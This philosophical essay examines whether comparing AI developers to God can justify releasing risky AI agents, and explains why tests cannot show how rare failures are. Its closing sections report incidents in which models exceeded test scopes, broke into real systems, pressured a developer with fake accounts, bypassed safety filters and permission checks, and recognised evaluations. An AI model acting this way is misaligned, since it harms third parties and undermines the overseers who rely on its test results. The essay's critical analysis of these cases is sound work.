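# Where the comparison between God and AI developers breaks down

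## The comparison between God and AI developers

The creator analogy compares AI developers' relationship to their systems with God's relationship to human beings. In mainstream Jewish, Christian and Muslim belief, God made free creatures who can do wrong, and many of them do. AI developers build systems that do things nobody programmed them to do, some of them harmful. Writers have used the analogy to warn makers about their duties, but it can also become an excuse. The excuse is that God may allow free creatures to do harm, developers are like God, and so developers may release AI agents that may do harm. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts over many steps with little human direction. Releasing one means making it available outside the company that built it, as a service or as a file that others can download and run. This release argument draws its force from an old debate in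 the philosophy of religion, and judging it requires some knowledge of that debate and of how developers make their systems.

### How developers make an AI model

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The output depends on billions of numbers called weights, which developers set through training rather than choosing them one by one. They start with random weights, run the model on an enormous collection of text and have it predict each next word or piece of a word. A training program compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of predictions, the model can produce fluent prose and working computer code. Developers then shape its behaviour by giving it examples of good answers, or by letting it attempt tasks and scoring each attempt,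 and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

The developer chooses the data, the scoring and the size of the model, and the training program sets the weights. Nobody can yet read a set of weights and list everything the model will do. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims and keep to the limits that its makers or users intend. A recurring problem is that a system can score well without achieving the intended aim. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) collects some early cases in which programs did what their designers had rewarded, which was only part of what the designers wanted. One program rode a simulated bicycle in circles around its target, another paused a game to avoid losing, and a third kept touching a football to earn credit for possession.

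### What classical theism says of God

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Western Concepts of God* defines theism as the view that God created and sustains the universe and has no limits in knowledge, power, presence or moral perfection. This view is orthodox in Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Classical theism adds that God depends on nothing else. Augustine held that God made the world out of nothing and was free not to make it. Plato's God, by contrast, gives order to material that already exists, and flaws in the material limit what he can achieve. An AI developer is more like Plato's God, since the chips, the training text and most of the methods come from other people and have defects of their own.

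According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of God*, theists largely accept that God is all-powerful, all-knowing and all good, but they dispute whether God is impassible, meaning that nothing outside God can affect God or cause God to suffer. Invulnerability matters more for the comparison with developers. It means that nothing God has made can harm, defeat or replace God. A believer who thinks that God grieves over human cruelty can still hold that no human being could weaken God or take God's place.

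Theologians have also long worried about comparisons like this. Thomas Aquinas, the medieval Christian philosopher, held that words such as "knows" apply to God only by analogy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought God's knowing is partly like Socrates' but differs in being complete, immediate and timeless. Anyone who argues from God to an AI developer therefore has to check whether the conclusion depends on a part of the word's meaning shared by both.

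### The problem of evil and the free-will defence

The problem of evil is the question of how a perfectly good, all-powerful and all-knowing God could allow evil. In 1955 the philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that the existence of such a God contradicts the existence of evil. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Problem of Evil* lays out the reasoning. An all-powerful God could prevent every evil, an all-knowing God would know about every evil and how to prevent it, and a perfectly good God would want to prevent it. If a God with all three qualities existed, there would be no evil, but evil plainly exists. On this view, any God that exists must fall short in power, knowledge or goodness.

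The argument's weak point is its assumption that a good being would want to eliminate every evil. A good mother can let a nurse give her daughter a painful polio vaccination, because protection from polio is a greater good that she cannot secure without the pain. Philosophers call this a morally sufficient reason. If God could have such a reason for allowing evil, then God's existence does not contradict the existence of evil.

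Plantinga's free will defense, in *God, Freedom, and Evil* (1977), rests on a few definitions. A person is free with respect to an action when no prior conditions or causal laws determine whether he will perform it or refrain. An action is morally significant for him when it would be wrong to do it and right to refrain, or the reverse. Keeping a promise usually qualifies, while choosing a breakfast cereal does not. He is significantly free when he is free with respect to a morally significant action. Moral evil is evil that results from free human activity, and natural evil is all other evil.

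The free-will defence goes as follows. A world with significantly free creatures who do more good than evil is more valuable, other things being equal, than a world with no free creatures. God can create such creatures but cannot cause them to do only what is right, because then they would not be doing it freely. So to make creatures capable of moral good, God must also make them capable of moral evil, and cannot then prevent them from doing it. Some of them did evil, but this counts against neither God's power nor God's goodness, since God could have ruled out moral evil only by ruling out moral good.

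Critics reply that an all-powerful God could have made only people who would always freely choose well. Plantinga answers that God may not have been able to do this, because free creatures decide what they do, and possibly every creature God could have made would have gone wrong at least once if left free. A deeper objection comes from compatibilists, who think that an action can be free even when prior causes determine it. If they are right, God could have arranged the causes so that everyone freely did right, and the defence fails. Its supporters therefore need a stronger kind of freedom, in which prior causes do not determine what a person does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this freedom with the case of a robot that deserves no praise for dropping a can in the recycling bin, because its program makes it do so, but the release argument has to put a machine in the role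 of the free creature.

### A defence and a theodicy

Plantinga aims to show only that God and evil are compatible. His method for proving that two statements can both be true is to find a third that is compatible with the first and that, together with it, entails the second. For example, someone might insist that thinking is just movement of the larynx, so Jones, whose larynx has not moved since April, cannot have been thinking in May. To answer this, it is enough to describe a possible case in which Jones spent May recovering from throat surgery and writing a fine paper on Kant, whether or not this ever happened. In the same way, the free-will defender needs only a possible story in which God has a good reason to allow evil. Adams (1985), in *Plantinga on the Problem of Evil*, quotes Plantinga's remark that the reason "need not be so much as plausible".

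A theodicy is more ambitious than a defense because it claims to give the true reasons that would justify God in allowing evil. Augustine argued that a creature that sins by free will is better than one that cannot sin because it has no free will, much as a runaway horse is better than a stone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theodicies* lists several burdens that a free-will theodicy carries and a defense does not. The theodicist must hold that human beings really do have undetermined freedom, and must show that this freedom is worth the terrible harm it allows. The theodicist must also explain why God does not step in after the choice and before the injury, for instance by making an attacker twist an ankle. Natural disasters and inherited diseases need a different explanation.

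The difference between a defense and a theodicy matters when we apply the reasoning to a company. A merely possible reason is enough to answer a charge of contradiction, but someone deciding whether to release a risky product needs reasons that are true and strong enough to justify it. A theodicy is therefore the closer model for that decision, and it carries the burden of showing that its reasons meet that standard.

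### Where the creator analogy comes from

The best-known version is Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus* (1818), in which the student Victor Frankenstein gives life to a creature and then abandons him. Two years later, after killing Victor's young brother William, the creature meets Victor on a glacier and says that Victor, as his maker, owes him care: "I ought to be thy Adam; but I am rather the fallen angel". He reminds Victor that he is stronger than Victor, promises to obey if Victor does his part, and threatens more deaths if Victor refuses. Victor admits to feeling, for the first time, that a creator has duties towards his creature.

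The creature learned the comparison from *Paradise Lost*, John Milton's epic about the fall of Satan and of Adam and Eve. Later in Shelley's *Frankenstein*, he describes finding a copy and reading it as true history. He says that Adam came from God's hands perfect and happy, under his Creator's special care, while he himself is wretched and alone. He also refuses to take the blame in the way the free-will defence requires, insisting that he was good until misery made him a fiend. Adam fell by knowingly doing wrong, as the Romantic Circles note on the passage points out, whereas the creature takes Satan's fall to have been part of the design. Shelley's comparison therefore works against Victor, who is in God's position and does not live up to it.

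Turing (1950), which proposed the imitation game as a test for machine thought, also considered a theological objection. It holds that no machine can think because thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to men and women but not to animals or machines. Turing accepted none of this but replied in theological terms. He argued that the objection implies a limit on God's power, since God could surely give a soul to an elephant, presumably along with a brain good enough to serve it, and could do the same for a machine. He added that people who build such machines no more usurp God's power of creating souls than parents do, because both provide "mansions for the souls that He creates".

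Turing then called all this mere speculation and said that theological arguments did not much impress him. A later paper, *God, souls, and Turing*, defends the objection. Turing's reply is useful for the creator analogy because it treats the makers of machines, like parents, as God's instruments, with God as a separate party.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote a short book on the theme, *God & Golem, Inc.*, in 1964, and by 2016 it had appeared in the AI safety literature. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker describe God as the original designer of biological robots, who had the same control problem with people that developers have with AI. They then list parallels between the two cases.

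| Religious idea | Proposed counterpart | What the counterpart is |
|---|---|---|
| Ten Commandments | Three Laws of Robotics | Isaac Asimov's fictional rules for robots |
| Second Coming | Singularity | A predicted moment when machines overtake human intelligence |
| Physical world | AI box | A sealed computing environment that confines an AI |
| Free will | Non-deterministic algorithm | A program whose input does not fix its next step |
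| Angels | Friendly AI | Powerful AI that reliably acts for human good |
| Religion | Machine ethics | The study of moral rules for machines |
| Purpose of life | Terminal goals | Goals that an agent pursues for their own sake |
| Souls | Uploads | Human minds copied into computers |

The pairings are given without argument, and some only roughly match. The free-will pairing is the weakest for this comparison. Plantinga warns against confusing freedom with unpredictability, since one can often predict what a good friend will freely do. A program that uses a random number is unpredictable, but that alone doesn't give it the power to choose between right and wrong.

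Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also draw a lesson opposite to that of the release argument. They write that centuries of law, education and religion have failed to make people safe, and that people will stay unsafe as long as they have choices. Some people raised to make serving God their final goal later reason their way out of it, and a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, might likewise reason its way out of being friendly to humans. So the premise that free creatures go wrong can just as well support keeping a system confined.

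### Developer as God, or AI as God

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker leave open whether God in their list corresponds to the programmer or to the superintelligence. If God corresponds to the superintelligence, they suggest, the problem may be harder than any that theologians have had to deal with, because it would require controlling God, which they say "we can't" do.

Writers compare God both to the people who make AI and to AI itself. In *AI and the Metaphor of the Divine*, Bylieva and Nordmann (2023) sort these comparisons under four headings: creation, omniscience, mystery and theodicy. Under creation, human makers resemble God, but in their view the resemblance is complete only when the creation becomes self-sufficient and rebels. Under the other three, the divine features belong mostly to the AI. It draws on vast streams of data about everyone, it reaches results by steps that people cannot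 follow, and people hope to add benevolence to its knowledge and power by building ethics into it.

Humans are the makers in one mapping and something like creatures in the other. An argument that switches between the two can go badly wrong. For example, a model may hold more medical knowledge than any doctor, but that does not give its developer foresight, and the developer may find the model harder to check. The creator analogy puts the developer in God's place. The release argument needs that mapping because it is meant to justify a developer's decision.

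### The differences that critics press

Mackie's puzzle arises only for a being with unlimited knowledge, unlimited power and perfect goodness. If the being lacks any of the three, the existence of evil is easy to explain. Believers don't want to give up any of them, and the free-will defence is meant to let them keep all three. AI developers are not all-knowing, all-powerful or perfectly good. When an AI agent does harm, the first explanations to check are that its developers did not foresee the harm, could not prevent it or did not care enough.

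The first difference is that developers have limited knowledge. Turing wrote that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated too hastily what they would do. He attributed the belief that machines cannot surprise anyone to the false assumption that a mind which takes in a fact sees all its consequences at once. Classical theists can credit God with this ability, which no developer comes close to having. The second difference is that developers have limited power. They can train, test and restrict a system without being sure of stopping it, and they cannot recall a copy that someone else has downloaded. The third is moral imperfection. The people who run AI companies have rivals, investors and ambitions, which can sway their judgment about acceptable risk.

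The last difference is that developers can suffer from what their systems do. Nothing human beings do can overthrow God, but developers live in the same world as the systems they make. An AI agent may also harm third parties who had no part in making, releasing or using it. In Shelley's *Frankenstein*, the creature's first victim is William, a child who had nothing to do with the experiment.

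## Writing the comparison out as an argument

Someone who calls AI developers godlike might mean that they are very powerful, that they owe their systems something, or only that they think too highly of themselves. None of these claims is an argument yet, so to judge the comparison we need to state a conclusion and the premises that lead to it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of an argument from analogy. One thing, the source, resembles another, the target, in some known respects. The source has a further feature. Therefore the target has that feature too, or one like it. The premises can all be true and the conclusion false, so they support the conclusion without proving it, sometimes only weakly. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and that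 several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think living creatures inhabit those planets. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected the argument because we know so little about what else might matter. Susan Stebbing, a later logician, thought the argument not implausible because Reid claimed so little.

In the release argument the source is God with human beings, the target is developers with AI agents, and the feature to carry over is a permission. A first version goes like this:

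1. God made human beings, who can do serious harm.
2. AI developers make AI agents, which can do serious harm.
3. God may allow human beings to do serious harm.
4. Therefore AI developers may release AI agents that may do serious harm.

An atheist will reject the premise about what God may do, but it is worth granting because the argument can fail even if that premise is true. The argument also needs more than slight support, because its conclusion is much bolder than Reid's. Reid asked his readers to take an idea seriously, whereas this conclusion would let a company put other people at risk.

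### Why counting similarities does not work

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse sorted the features of two compared things into three groups, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates with the model of a gas as a crowd of billiard balls. The positive analogy is what the two things share, such as having mass. The negative analogy is what they do not share, such as the balls' colour. The neutral analogy is the features that nobody has yet been able to place in either group, and scientists find these useful because each one suggests something to investigate.

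According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, investigators ideally end up sorting every neutral feature into one of the other groups. The results can be disappointing. For example, Niels Bohr's model of the atom matched real hydrogen atoms well but failed for atoms with more than one electron.

The creator analogy has positive, negative and neutral features. On the positive side, God and AI developers both create agents whose individual acts they do not choose, and some of those acts do harm. The negative features include that God, unlike AI developers, needs no materials and has no competitors or body. One neutral feature is whether an AI agent has anything like the freedom that Plantinga attributes to people, which the release argument treats as settled.

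Comparing the number of entries on each side can mislead, because some resemblances are plainly irrelevant. For example, "has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments, but the fact that swans of the same colour often gather in groups is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so. Mill thought that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant makes the conclusion a little more probable.

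A similarity can even count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which might suggest that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today. But ancient Mars is the better candidate for life, because cold hinders life.

The short version of the release argument has the same fault. It relies on the similarity that God and AI developers both create things that can do serious harm. God needs an excuse for creating beings with that ability, and the excuse has to come from somewhere else. If AI agents have the ability too, their developers also need an excuse, and the similarity doesn't provide one.

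### Finding the features that produce the conclusion

Hesse required that, in the source (the case being argued from), the shared features be causally linked to the feature being inferred. She also rejected an analogy once someone found an essential difference between the two cases. Physicists had compared heat conduction to the flow of a fluid, and she thought the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat, unlike the fluid, is not conserved. But what counts as essential depends on what someone wants to conclude.

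Paul Bartha, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on analogy, therefore starts from the conclusion and works back. He asks for a clear connection, in the source, between the shared features and the further feature being inferred. He then asks whether the same kind of connection could hold in the target, or whether a critical difference would prevent it.

His example comes from geometry. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. Does the cube likewise have the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area? The answer depends on why the result holds for rectangles, so listing the many differences between rectangles and boxes would not help. If a rectangle has sides *a* and *b*, the perimeter fixes the sum *a* + *b*, the area is the product *ab*, and two positive numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal.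 For a box with sides *a*, *b* and *c*, the surface area fixes the sum *ab* + *bc* + *ca*, and the product of those three terms is the square of the volume. Three positive numbers with a fixed sum also have their largest product when they are equal, so the box with the largest volume is a cube. The reason the result holds for rectangles also applies to boxes, despite the extra dimension.

Judges reason in a similar way. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords found a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The manufacturer could have foreseen harm from carelessness, and the consumer had no chance to examine the contents. A later court extended the principle to engineers whose negligent repairs caused a lift to collapse, even though lifts have little in common with ginger beer. The principle did not cover a workman injured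 by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects.

To assess the release argument, then, we need to know what makes it permissible for God to allow serious harm. Some believers say that God must have good reasons but that humans cannot know them. That may be reasonable for a believer to say, but it doesn't help a developer, because nobody can check whether unknown reasons also apply to a software company.

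### The release argument in full

A theodicy at least gives God's reasons for allowing evil. In *The Problem of Evil*, Swinburne (1995) starts with the example of a parent, who may take a child to have a tooth filled for the sake of the child's dental health, although it hurts. A stranger may not do this without the parents' permission, however good the result. Swinburne then argues that a perfectly good God can allow an evil if (1) allowing it, or something equally bad, is the only morally permissible way to bring about some good, (2) God does bring about that good, (3) God has the right to allow the evil, and (4) the expected value of allowing it is positive, which roughly means that the good is greater than the probable amount of evil.

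Behind these requirements stand several facts about God that the short version left out. With them written in, the release argument becomes much longer:

1. A maker may let its agents loose, although they may do serious harm, if all of the following are true:
   - the maker knows what it is permitting;
   - it can limit the harm and repair the harm it does not prevent;
   - it is perfectly good;
   - it has the right to decide for the people at risk;
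   - nothing it has made can harm, defeat or replace it;
   - its agents have a freedom of great value, which they could not have without being able to do harm.
2. All of this is true of God, so God may allow human beings to do serious harm.
3. All of this is also true of AI developers.
4. Therefore AI developers may release AI agents that may do serious harm.

Aristotle described this kind of reasoning, which goes from one case to a general rule and then to a new case. His example was that the Thebans' war against the Phocians was evil, so war against neighbours is evil, so it would be evil for Athens to fight Thebes. Once someone has stated the rule, the original case matters much less. Here nearly all the doubt is about whether the six conditions hold for AI developers, which no fact about God can settle.

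Each condition matters in God's case. To tell whether the expected value was positive, a maker would need some knowledge of the possible harms and their likelihood, but would not need to foresee every act. Swinburne says that if it is logically impossible to know a future free choice, then even an all-knowing God does not know it, although God chose to accept that limit by giving people free choices.

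The argument includes the ability to limit and repair harm because Swinburne does not think that God may allow just anything. Earthly suffering is limited in intensity and ends when a person dies, after roughly eighty years. God must not take back more than he gives, so if someone's life on Earth is bad on balance, God has a duty to make up for it after death.

A perfectly good maker would not allow harm out of carelessness or for its own benefit. Swinburne thinks the right to decide for others comes from something like parenthood. In his view, a parent may let one son suffer somewhat for the good of the boy's brother but may not do this to a stranger, and God has far more of this right than parents do because God is so much more the source of everyone's life. The other safeguards depend on God's invulnerability, because if human beings could overpower God, God might lose the ability to stop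 the harm or to compensate anyone for it.

On freedom, Swinburne imagines a father who asks his elder son to look after the younger one, but adds that he will watch every move and step in the moment anything goes wrong. The elder son could fairly reply that he has not been given much to do. Swinburne thinks people who could help but never hurt each other would likewise have very little responsibility for each other. According to a passage quoted in *Swinburne's response to the problem of evil*, a God who gives people this freedom gives up control over whether they do evil.

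Many people will think that Swinburne's God allows far too much. Swinburne himself admits to "considerable initial sympathy" with the objection that the slave trade and Hiroshima were too terrible to allow for the sake of a greater good. If that objection succeeds, developers can't use God's case to justify what they allow, and even if it fails, they still have to meet the conditions.

Developers have an easier task than God in one respect, because they can point to practical limits, as the parent does in saying that there was no painless way to fill the tooth. An all-powerful being could give the child healthy teeth without any drilling, so only a logical impossibility would excuse God. A developer that cites practical limits would still have to show that it could not get the same benefit from a more restricted agent or a later release.

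A release also isn't necessarily wrong when a condition fails. The rule gives one set of circumstances in which a maker may take the risk, and there may be others. Surgeons are not perfectly good, yet they may operate on people who consent. A developer might likewise defend a release by pointing to consent, tested safeguards and large benefits. That could be a good defence, but the comparison with God would add nothing to it.

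### A harmless difference and a fatal one

A critic of the creator analogy can list many differences between God and AI developers, but most will be irrelevant. We can test whether a difference matters by changing that feature in God's case and checking whether he would still have the permission.

The fact that developers have bodies and God does not is no objection to the release argument. If God had a body that nothing could injure, and still had unlimited knowledge, power and goodness, every reason that Swinburne gives for God's permission would remain. Human bodies are easy to injure, but an objection based on that is about vulnerability and should be put that way.

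Some people's lives are short and terrible, often because of what other people did to them. Swinburne says God owes these people compensation after death and has the power to provide it. Without that power, God would have taken back more than he gave, and by Swinburne's own account would have had no right to do so. An AI developer lacks that power. It can pay a dead person's family, but it cannot give anything to the person who died. This difference defeats the release argument for deadly harms, but it matters much less for a lost sum of money, which a company can repay.

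### Philo's attack on reasoning from human makers to God

The best-known criticism of comparisons between God and human makers comes from the philosopher David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, published in 1779, three years after his death. The book has three main speakers. Cleanthes argues that the world is one great machine, made up of countless smaller ones, and that its parts fit together much as the parts of human inventions do. He reasons that similar effects have similar causes, so the maker of the world must be something like a human mind, though much greater. Demea, who is strictly orthodox, thinks that God is beyond any such comparison. Philo is a sceptic, and most readers take him to be Hume's main spokesman.

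Philo's first complaint is that the resemblance is too weak. If we have seen that blood circulates in some people, we can be sure that it circulates in others. If we have seen it only in frogs and fishes, we can still make a good guess about people. But some people concluded from the circulation of blood in animals that sap circulates in plants, and they were wrong. We know that a house had a builder because we have experience of houses and builders, but nobody has experience of the origin of worlds. Philo also doubts that we can reason from one small part of nature to the whole, and asks whether watching a hair grow would teach us how a man comes into being.

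Later, Philo accepts Cleanthes' method to see where it leads. If God is like a human maker, we have no reason to suppose that God never makes mistakes. Nor do we have reason to call God infinite, since the world we observe is finite. An impressive ship may be the work of a dull carpenter who copied a design that others had improved over centuries. Perhaps many worlds were "botched and bungled" before this one. Large teams build ships and cities, so perhaps several gods made the world. For all Cleanthes can tell, the world was "the first rude essay of some infant deity", who was ashamed of the result and abandoned it. It could also be the work of a minor god whose superiors laugh at it, or of a very old one who has since died.

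Cleanthes rejects all these suggestions, but they don't frighten him. He points out that each still includes a designer, which he says is enough for him. It may be enough to argue that some designer exists, but it leaves us knowing almost nothing about what the designer is like, and Philo's God might be careless or incompetent.

### Which of Philo's objections still apply to AI developers

Cleanthes reasons from human makers to God. The release argument runs in the opposite direction, which removes one of the difficulties Philo raises but makes several others worse.

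The complaint about experience no longer applies to the target of the comparison, because although we have never watched a world begin, many people have watched a company train an AI model, and others can question them about it. The problem is now with the source, God. Someone who wants to know whether a company may take a certain risk can look at its test results, safeguards and past accidents. Arguing from God means setting this evidence aside and reasoning from a case we know much less about.

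Philo also said that finite effects do not prove infinite attributes. Similarly, the release argument assumes a maker with infinite attributes and bases the permission on them, so the permission does not automatically extend to a maker with only some knowledge and some power. A developer that foresees half of the harm does not get half of the permission either, because the harm it failed to foresee may be the worst.

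Philo offered the infant deity and the copying carpenter as absurd consequences of Cleanthes' view, but neither is absurd as a description of AI developers. Developers work in large teams, borrow methods from one another, learn by trial and error and abandon many of their attempts. If developers resemble any god, it is one of Philo's, and nobody has written a theodicy defending an infant deity's decision to make a world.

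Hume has Philo concede that human misery may be compatible with a perfectly good and powerful God. But Philo says "a mere possible compatibility is not sufficient" if Cleanthes wants to infer God's goodness from the world. A person could assume there were hidden reasons for the misery if they already had solid grounds for believing in God's goodness, but not if they had to judge the maker by the results. The public has to judge AI developers by their results and conduct, so it has no grounds for giving them the trust that a believer gives God.

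Philo also describes a badly planned house, noisy, confusing and dark, and always too hot or too cold. The architect explains that moving any one door or window would make things worse. Philo says this may be true, but we would still blame the architect, who could have drawn up a better plan at the start. We can give the same reply to a developer who says that any further restriction would spoil its agent. That may be true of the agent it has built, but it leaves open whether the developer should have built a different one. Philo adds that nobody calls a builder prudent if he starts on a plan he lacks the means to finish.

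Perhaps the defender of the release argument should drop the assumption that God is perfect. Cleanthes suggests that God may be finite, though far better and wiser than any human, and may have had to accept some evils to avoid greater ones. Such a God is much more like an AI developer, and I think this is the defender's best version of the comparison. But a finite maker has to show that the lesser evil was necessary and that the maker was wise and good enough to choose it, and the comparison cannot establish either point about the developer.

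### Using intuitions about AI to test claims about God

The comparison can also run from AI to God. Philosophers of religion have begun to ask what humans and artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) would owe each other, and what the answer would imply about God.

Making someone could create duties on either side. Creatures might owe their creator worship, obedience or gratitude. One traditional view, which perhaps goes back to John Locke, bases God's authority on something like a property right over the world. A creator might also owe its creatures love, or rescue from evil. Some theists deny this and hold that nothing requires a perfect being to promote human well-being.

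If it seems absurd that an AI should worship the people who made it, that is some evidence that if humans ought to worship God, the reason is not simply that God made them. Anyone who thinks it is may have to accept that AI would owe humanity worship too. Similarly, if it seems clear that human makers would have to look after the well-being of an AI they had created, it becomes harder to say that God has no such duty to people, and the problem of evil becomes more pressing. The inference also works in reverse, since if creators as such have no duty to look after their creatures, human makers would have no such duty to AI either.

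These tests need the same care as the release argument. Perhaps God deserves worship for being both a creator and perfectly good. If so, our intuition about AI engineers can't show whether God deserves worship, because the engineers are not perfectly good. An intuition about AI can test a claim about God only if the claim depends entirely on features that God and AI engineers share. The duty to look after one's creatures seems better suited to this kind of test than worship, since ordinary parents have a similar duty without being perfect.

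Even if philosophers settled all of these questions, they would know only what a maker and its creature owe each other. Someone an AI agent injures is usually neither the maker nor the creature. This problem does not arise in the same way for God, because in classical theism God made both the victim and the wrongdoer.

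## What developers can and cannot foresee

The release argument requires the maker to know what it is permitting. In classical theism, God meets this condition because God knows every evil that a decision will allow and the reasons for allowing it, whether or not humans can work them out. An AI developer knows much less, because training is imprecise and nobody can tell how a model will behave by inspecting its weights. The developer has to run the model on some tasks and infer from the results how it will behave on all the others.

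This difference alone doesn't settle the matter, since Swinburne's rule doesn't require a maker to foresee each act. An insurance company can't say which houses will burn down next year, but it knows roughly how many will and what they will cost. A developer with an equally good estimate of how often and how seriously its agent would do harm could fairly claim to know what it was permitting. But insurers have long records of fires in ordinary houses, while developers have to make their first estimates before the public has used the model, from tests that may not resemble its later use.

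### Why tests miss things

A model that behaves well in familiar situations may behave badly in a new one, and nobody can write a test for a situation that nobody has thought of. Some of the most informative cases have come about by accident. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests new models, once set up a hacking exercise incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. AISI reports that the model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems. This did no damage, but it set off a security alert. A tester who used only solvable tasks could not have seen how the model responded to an impossible one.

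A more serious case followed in July 2026, when AISI asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and gave it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off during the test, so nine in 43 is not an estimate for the public version, but the incident shows how far an agent can stray from an ordinary-looking task.

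Users can also surprise developers, because a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had expert teams use it on difficult scientific problems, as part of checking whether it could help someone develop a new biological weapon. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce their reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for an earlier one. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepted Anthropic's judgment that the model had not crossed its danger threshold. But he also predicted that someone will eventually find a way around these models' weaknesses, and was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". That person may well have skills or tools that the test teams lacked.

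Even a use the developer planned for can go differently in the real world. A practice network has no real owner, and a mistake on it harms nobody. Testers can also lose track of whether a network is real. In four cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner, the instructions to Claude models said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The models got into real organisations' systems without permission.

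Anthropic then had trouble finding out what had happened. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). That search missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth incident, from January 2026, only after noticing the gap in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. The knowledge condition is usually stated in terms of the future, but God's knowledge also covers the past and present, whereas Anthropic took more than half a year to learn what its own model had done.

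### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose that a developer runs an agent on *n* test tasks and sees no failures. Call the agent's true failure rate *p*. If the tests are independent, the probability of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

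With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. An agent that failed at that rate would fail about 10,000 times in 10 million tasks and would still have a 1 in 20 chance of passing all 3,000 tests. The true rate could be far lower, even zero, but the tests alone don't establish that.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 10 million tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
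| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 10 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

A 0.1% bound on the failure rate may be good enough when a failure means a badly formatted spreadsheet. If a failure could kill someone, the developer would want to expect less than one failure over the whole period of use. After *n* tests without a failure, the bound on the expected number of failures in *N* tasks is 3*N*/*n*. To bring that below one, the developer would need to run more than three tests, all without a failure, for every task the agent will ever perform. No company could do this for a widely used agent, so for the most serious harms it has to rely on other evidence, such as an understanding of how the model works or limits on what the agent can reach.

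Testing finds common failures much more easily than rare ones. In just 43 runs, AISI saw Mythos 5 exceed its task nine times. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Claude Mythos 5.1 and reports the results in the model's *System Card* (2026), a document about its abilities and risks. The model sometimes worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very occasionally it started helper agents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. If the rate were exactly 0.01%, 3,000 independent tests would have about a 74% chance of finding no such case. Anthropic says, somewhat reassuringly, that in these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal.

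The formula also depends on how the developer chose the tests. Rewording one task 3,000 times is much closer to running one test than to running 3,000. The test tasks also have to be a fair sample of the tasks users will set, and the agent has to behave the same way on both.

### When a model can recognise a test

Researchers say that a model suspects a test when its written reasoning raises the possibility, or when its internal activity shows a pattern associated with being tested. If the model behaves better whenever these signs are present, developers can't use a clean record to predict what it does when they are absent. Similarly, if a driver slows down at every speed camera he sees, we learn almost nothing about his speed elsewhere from his lack of fines.

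Current models often show signs of suspecting that they are being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) draws on the institute's tests of models before release. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, also covers this finding and reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

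The effect on the 3/*n* bound could be large. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests but shows signs of suspecting a test in 96% of them. That leaves 120 tests without such signs, and a bound of 3/120, or 2.5%, would allow up to 250,000 failures in 10 million tasks. This is a worst case, because it assumes that the other 2,880 tests provide no evidence about ordinary use. A model may consider whether it is in a test and then do exactly what it would have done anyway. Anthropic asks for this kind of consistency in its published principles for Claude, and if the company could show that Claude behaves this way, the original bound would still hold.

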